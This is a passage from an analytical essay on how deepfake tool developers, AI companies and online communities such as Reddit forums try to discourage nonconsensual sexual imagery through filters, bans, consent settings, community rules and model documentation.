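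Participants had discussed a filter against pornography. One leader predicted that somebody would copy the code without the filter and that users would move to a new community with no ethical rules. Many participants also thought that deepfake technology would spread whatever they did. A more hopeful participant said that restrictions in the code "would stop a lot of people already", though not highly skilled programmers. Evidence that modest obstacles put off casual users gives his view some support.

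The leaders used the power they thought they had by publicly opposing deepfakes made without consent, refusing to help anyone make pornography and banning people who discussed it in their chat server. Beginners often need help, so this may have stopped some of them, but others could have gone to MrDeepFakes, where members were happy to teach. One leader also admitted that crash reports sometimes revealed pornographic uses, which he ignored because the reports helped him improve the software.

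Restrictions imposed by other companies also helped to produce a norm among the deepfake project's developers. Google had removed the project from search results, and GitHub, which hosts its code, had put its page behind a login. One leader said the project's public statements were a response to this. Widder and colleagues chose the project because it was unusually willing to discuss ethics, so other deepfake projects probably did less to discourage misuse.

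Builders can also pass on norms without meaning to. Training an add-on requires a caption for each picture, and most people generate these automatically. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning software for about 11,000 popular models on Civitai. More than 70% of these used a vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexually explicit labels. Someone who wants to train a model on ordinary photographs of an actress may therefore start with labels devised for sexualised drawings. The same software can also help prevent abuse. Haidra, a service that provides shared computing power, uses it to detect and block abusive images.

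### Rules that communities write for themselves

Besides developers, users can set limits on AI through the rules of their online communities. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) examined the published rules of more than 300,000 Reddit communities. The number with rules about AI more than doubled between July 2023 and November 2024, but these were still only 1.2% of the communities tracked. Among the largest 1% of communities, 17% had such rules.

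These communities mostly cited quality and authenticity as their reasons. An art forum may ban AI images because they look bad or because nobody drew them. This can keep some abusive images out, but abuse isn't the reason for the ban. Concern for quality can also accompany abuse, as it did at MrDeepFakes, where moderators wanted better deepfakes. A ban based on poor quality also becomes harder to defend as the images improve, unlike a rule about consent.

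### Would companies do it, and would users listen?

Companies often profit when they place few limits on how people use their tools. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win attention and perhaps advertising money, and X's head of product boasted of record engagement during the Grok surge. But OpenAI still built consent settings into Sora, so commercial companies can adopt such measures. Nudify sites differ because they sell abuse, so it makes more sense to press the companies they rely on, such as app stores and payment firms, than to ask the sites to promote better norms.

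Users may also distrust moral messages from a company, especially one whose owner has just laughed at the abuse. Gibson and colleagues note that deepfake communities already distrust moderators after earlier crackdowns. A refusal still withholds the image, even if the user ignores the explanation. Consent settings may avoid some of this distrust because they convey the wishes of the person in the picture rather than the company's opinion.

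The objection is strongest for open-weight models, since the developer usually has no contact with people who have downloaded one. The face-swapping project kept some influence because its users came back for help, but 4chan's users can get help from each other. That leaves developers mostly with the documentation that comes with a model. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) analysed 265 such documents and found that they mainly described ethical problems and restricted certain uses, with few concrete suggestions for reducing the risks. Many people who use these models probably never see the documentation, since the operator of a nudify site, for example, has no reason to show customers the warnings that came with the open-weight model it runs on.
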